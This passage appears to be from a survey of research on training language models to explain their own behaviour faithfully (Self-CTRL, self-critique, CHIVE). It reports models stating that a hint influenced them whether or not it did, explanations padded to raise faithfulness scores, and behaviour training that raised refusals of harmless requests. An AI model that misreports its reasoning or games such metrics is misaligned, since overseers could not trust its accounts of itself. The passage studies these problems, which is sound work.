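The first test of explanation training in Self-CTRL used an artificial task where φ can be calculated exactly. A model learned to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and was told the bias of only 50 of them. Self-CTRL then trained the model to state biases that matched its own flips for another 40 coins. On the remaining ten coins, the R² between the stated biases and the model's flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model told the true biases of all 90 other coins scored 0.62.

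The second experiment was about when Llama 3.1 8B refuses a request. A panel of language model judges, each assigned a different ethical theory, scored whether the response followed the rule. The table shows three results in per cent. The first is the simulatability gain, the normalised measure that Mayne and colleagues used, here for predicting refusals on 400 borderline requests. The second is how often the model refused requests that it should refuse according to its rule, which Gemini wrote for this test. The third is the share of harmful requests in a standard safety test that the model complied with.

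| Training | Simulatability gain | Predicted refusals that occurred | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9 | 36 | 15.0 |
| Explanations only | 81 | 92 | – |
| Behaviour only | −29 | 62 | 0.5 |
| Both | 66 | 91 | 3.5 |

Explanation training made the rules far more useful for prediction. Behaviour training made the model safer, but the simulator then predicted less accurately with the model's rules than without them. Behaviour training also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 10 per cent. The effects of the two kinds of training were not fully separate, since explanation training also made harmful requests succeed somewhat less often, despite a penalty meant to keep behaviour fixed.

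Training can make a model's explanations consistent with its behaviour without making them informative. Pres and colleagues found that models often settled on a rule such as "be safe", which fits almost any response. A model that refused every request, and gave that as its rule, would also be perfectly consistent. To prevent this, they prescribed what a rule must cover, penalised unnecessary refusals and used judges with conflicting views, who tend to disagree about vague rules. The training requests also have to include both some that the model accepts and some that it refuses. Qwen3-8B complied so readily that its behaviour gave little evidence about when it would refuse.

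### Revising an explanation without training

Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, left the model's weights unchanged. The model answers a question and explains its answer. Then, over three rounds, it receives feedback and revises the explanation. The feedback is either the model's own written critique or a list of the five input words that mattered most to the answer. Wang and Atanasova obtained the list by asking the model or by calculating attributions from its attention or gradients.

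They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on ComVE, ECQA and e-SNLI by inserting random words into the inputs. When an insertion changed a model's prediction, the model's explanation initially omitted the inserted word 54.8 per cent of the time. Three rounds of written critique lowered this to 47.6 per cent. The word lists lowered it to 37.2 per cent when the model chose the words, 36.3 per cent when they were chosen using gradients, and 36.0 per cent when they were chosen using attention.

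Word lists make this test easier to pass, because it only checks whether the inserted word appears in the explanation. If an input has 20 words and the model includes five random ones in its explanation, it would include the inserted word a quarter of the time by chance, lowering the average omission rate from 54.8 to about 41 per cent. This is a rough estimate, since real inputs vary in length and models do not always use every word they are given, but it suggests that much of the improvement could come from mentioning more words. A measure like Siegel and colleagues' correlation would penalise irrelevant mentions, but Wang and Atanasova used only the omission rate.

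Explanations grew longer with each round as the omission rate fell. Length alone does not explain the drop, because written critiques produced the longest explanations and the smallest improvement. The three word lists gave similar results, which suggests that asking a model which words mattered works about as well as calculating it, at least for this test.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

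Planted cues are easy to test, but they are also unusually easy for a model to explain, because it has seen many examples of the kind of thing it should mention. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for the causes of odd behaviour in ordinary use. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another model picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

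In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. The function multiplies a random number by "max", rounds the result down and adds "min". When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this error once in 30 responses. In another case, Qwen3-8B always chose *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 television shows and gave the show's popularity as the reason. After the show was moved from the start of the list to the end, the model chose it 4 times in 30.

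Karvonen and colleagues used these investigations to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B in two separate ways. In *prediction training*, the model is given its own response and a proposed edit, and answers yes or no to whether the edit would change its behaviour. In *explanation training*, the model is asked why it behaved as it did and learns to write the investigator's full report, including the causes, the edits that support them and the measured rates.

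Prediction training improved both models' performance on new investigations, including some from a different source of prompts, and on planted hints that were not part of their training. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing a user's opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it said so in 82 per cent of the cases where this was true and 9 per cent of those where it was not. The trained models were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 was when given only the same conversation.

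This does not show that the models learned to observe their own reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on Qwen3-8B's investigations, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The same held with the roles reversed. Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, but in a different task and without this training.

Explanation training gave mixed results. Five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits in new investigations. The untrained models' explanations helped none of them. The trained models' explanations helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this drop to confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, which were often wrong. They add that strong simulators have little to gain because they already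 predict well from the conversation alone, and that an explanation of a long conversation may not cover the edit being tested.

The form of the training probably contributed as well. The model is trained to imitate the reports, like the human explanations in e-SNLI, whereas a yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong. It learns to write that renaming a parameter cuts an error to 3 per cent without having run the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues also say that many of the reports are likely to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. Another advantage of a yes-or-no question is that it specifies which feature to consider, whereas to write an explanation the model has to pick out the feature from the whole conversation. The cue that Hase and Potts moved to the counterfactual question caused the same difficulty.

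### Higher scores without more faithful explanations

Explanation training also affected how the two models explained answers to questions with planted hints. The table shows the percentage of explanations that attributed the answer to the hint, both when the hint had changed the answer and when it had not. In the opinion task, the hint is a user's view of who was at fault in a personal dispute. In the knowledge task, it points to one option in a multiple-choice question.

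| Model | Opinion, hint mattered | Opinion, hint did not matter | Knowledge, hint mattered | Knowledge, hint did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 84 | 82 | 59 | 58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before | 0 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after | 61 | 31 | 70 | 29 |

On the opinion task, Qwen3-8B learned to say that the hint had influenced its answer almost regardless of whether it had. A test that counted only acknowledgements of influential hints would record this as an improvement from 1 to 84 per cent. The larger model learned to distinguish the two cases to some extent, reporting influence about twice as often for influential hints as for the others, but it also made many more false reports than before. The G-mean that Hase and Potts used would reveal this problem because it takes false reports of influence into account.

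Naming more features can also raise other scores. Karvonen and colleagues found that untrained models often wrote longer explanations with more guesses, which raised their scores on measures that check only whether the true cause appears somewhere in the explanation. When they looked only at investigations with a single clear cause, all the trained models named that cause more often than before training. They treat this result as preliminary because the same system produced both the training reports and the causes used for grading.

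Reinforcement learning can favour longer text in the same way. When Hase and Potts trained a model by rewarding its best samples without rewriting any, its reasoning grew from 137 to 187 words on average. With rewriting, the model scored higher on new cues (81 against 67) while the length hardly changed (133 words), so the higher score did not require longer reasoning.

The choice of simulator matters most when the score is used as a reward. Based on Karvonen and colleagues' results, a developer who used Gemma 3 12B as the simulator might reward the same confident explanations that mislead Claude Opus 4.8. A weak simulator can gain accuracy from a plausible account of the task even if some details are wrong, while a strong one loses accuracy by relying on the wrong details. Testing the trained model's explanations on a stronger simulator than the one used in training would catch some of these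 cases.

### Human explanations and behavioural rewards together

None of these five methods combines a reward based on the model's behaviour with explanations written by people. The closest earlier work is *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, which used two datasets with human explanations. Hase and Potts report that this study also trained models to write explanations that better helped a simulator predict the models' answers.

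Human explanations and behavioural rewards could conflict. For the model that relies on "sleeping", the human explanation cites the tide, while a behavioural reward would train the model to name the word. Self-CTRL's behaviour training suggests a way to use both, by keeping the human reason fixed and training the model's answers to follow it. The model would then have to answer "entailment" when the family is asleep in bed, because the human reason no longer applies. In the refusal experiment, though, Pres and colleagues used only rules the model had written. Applying the method to human explanations would also require a judge that can tell what an explanation of one example implies about another.
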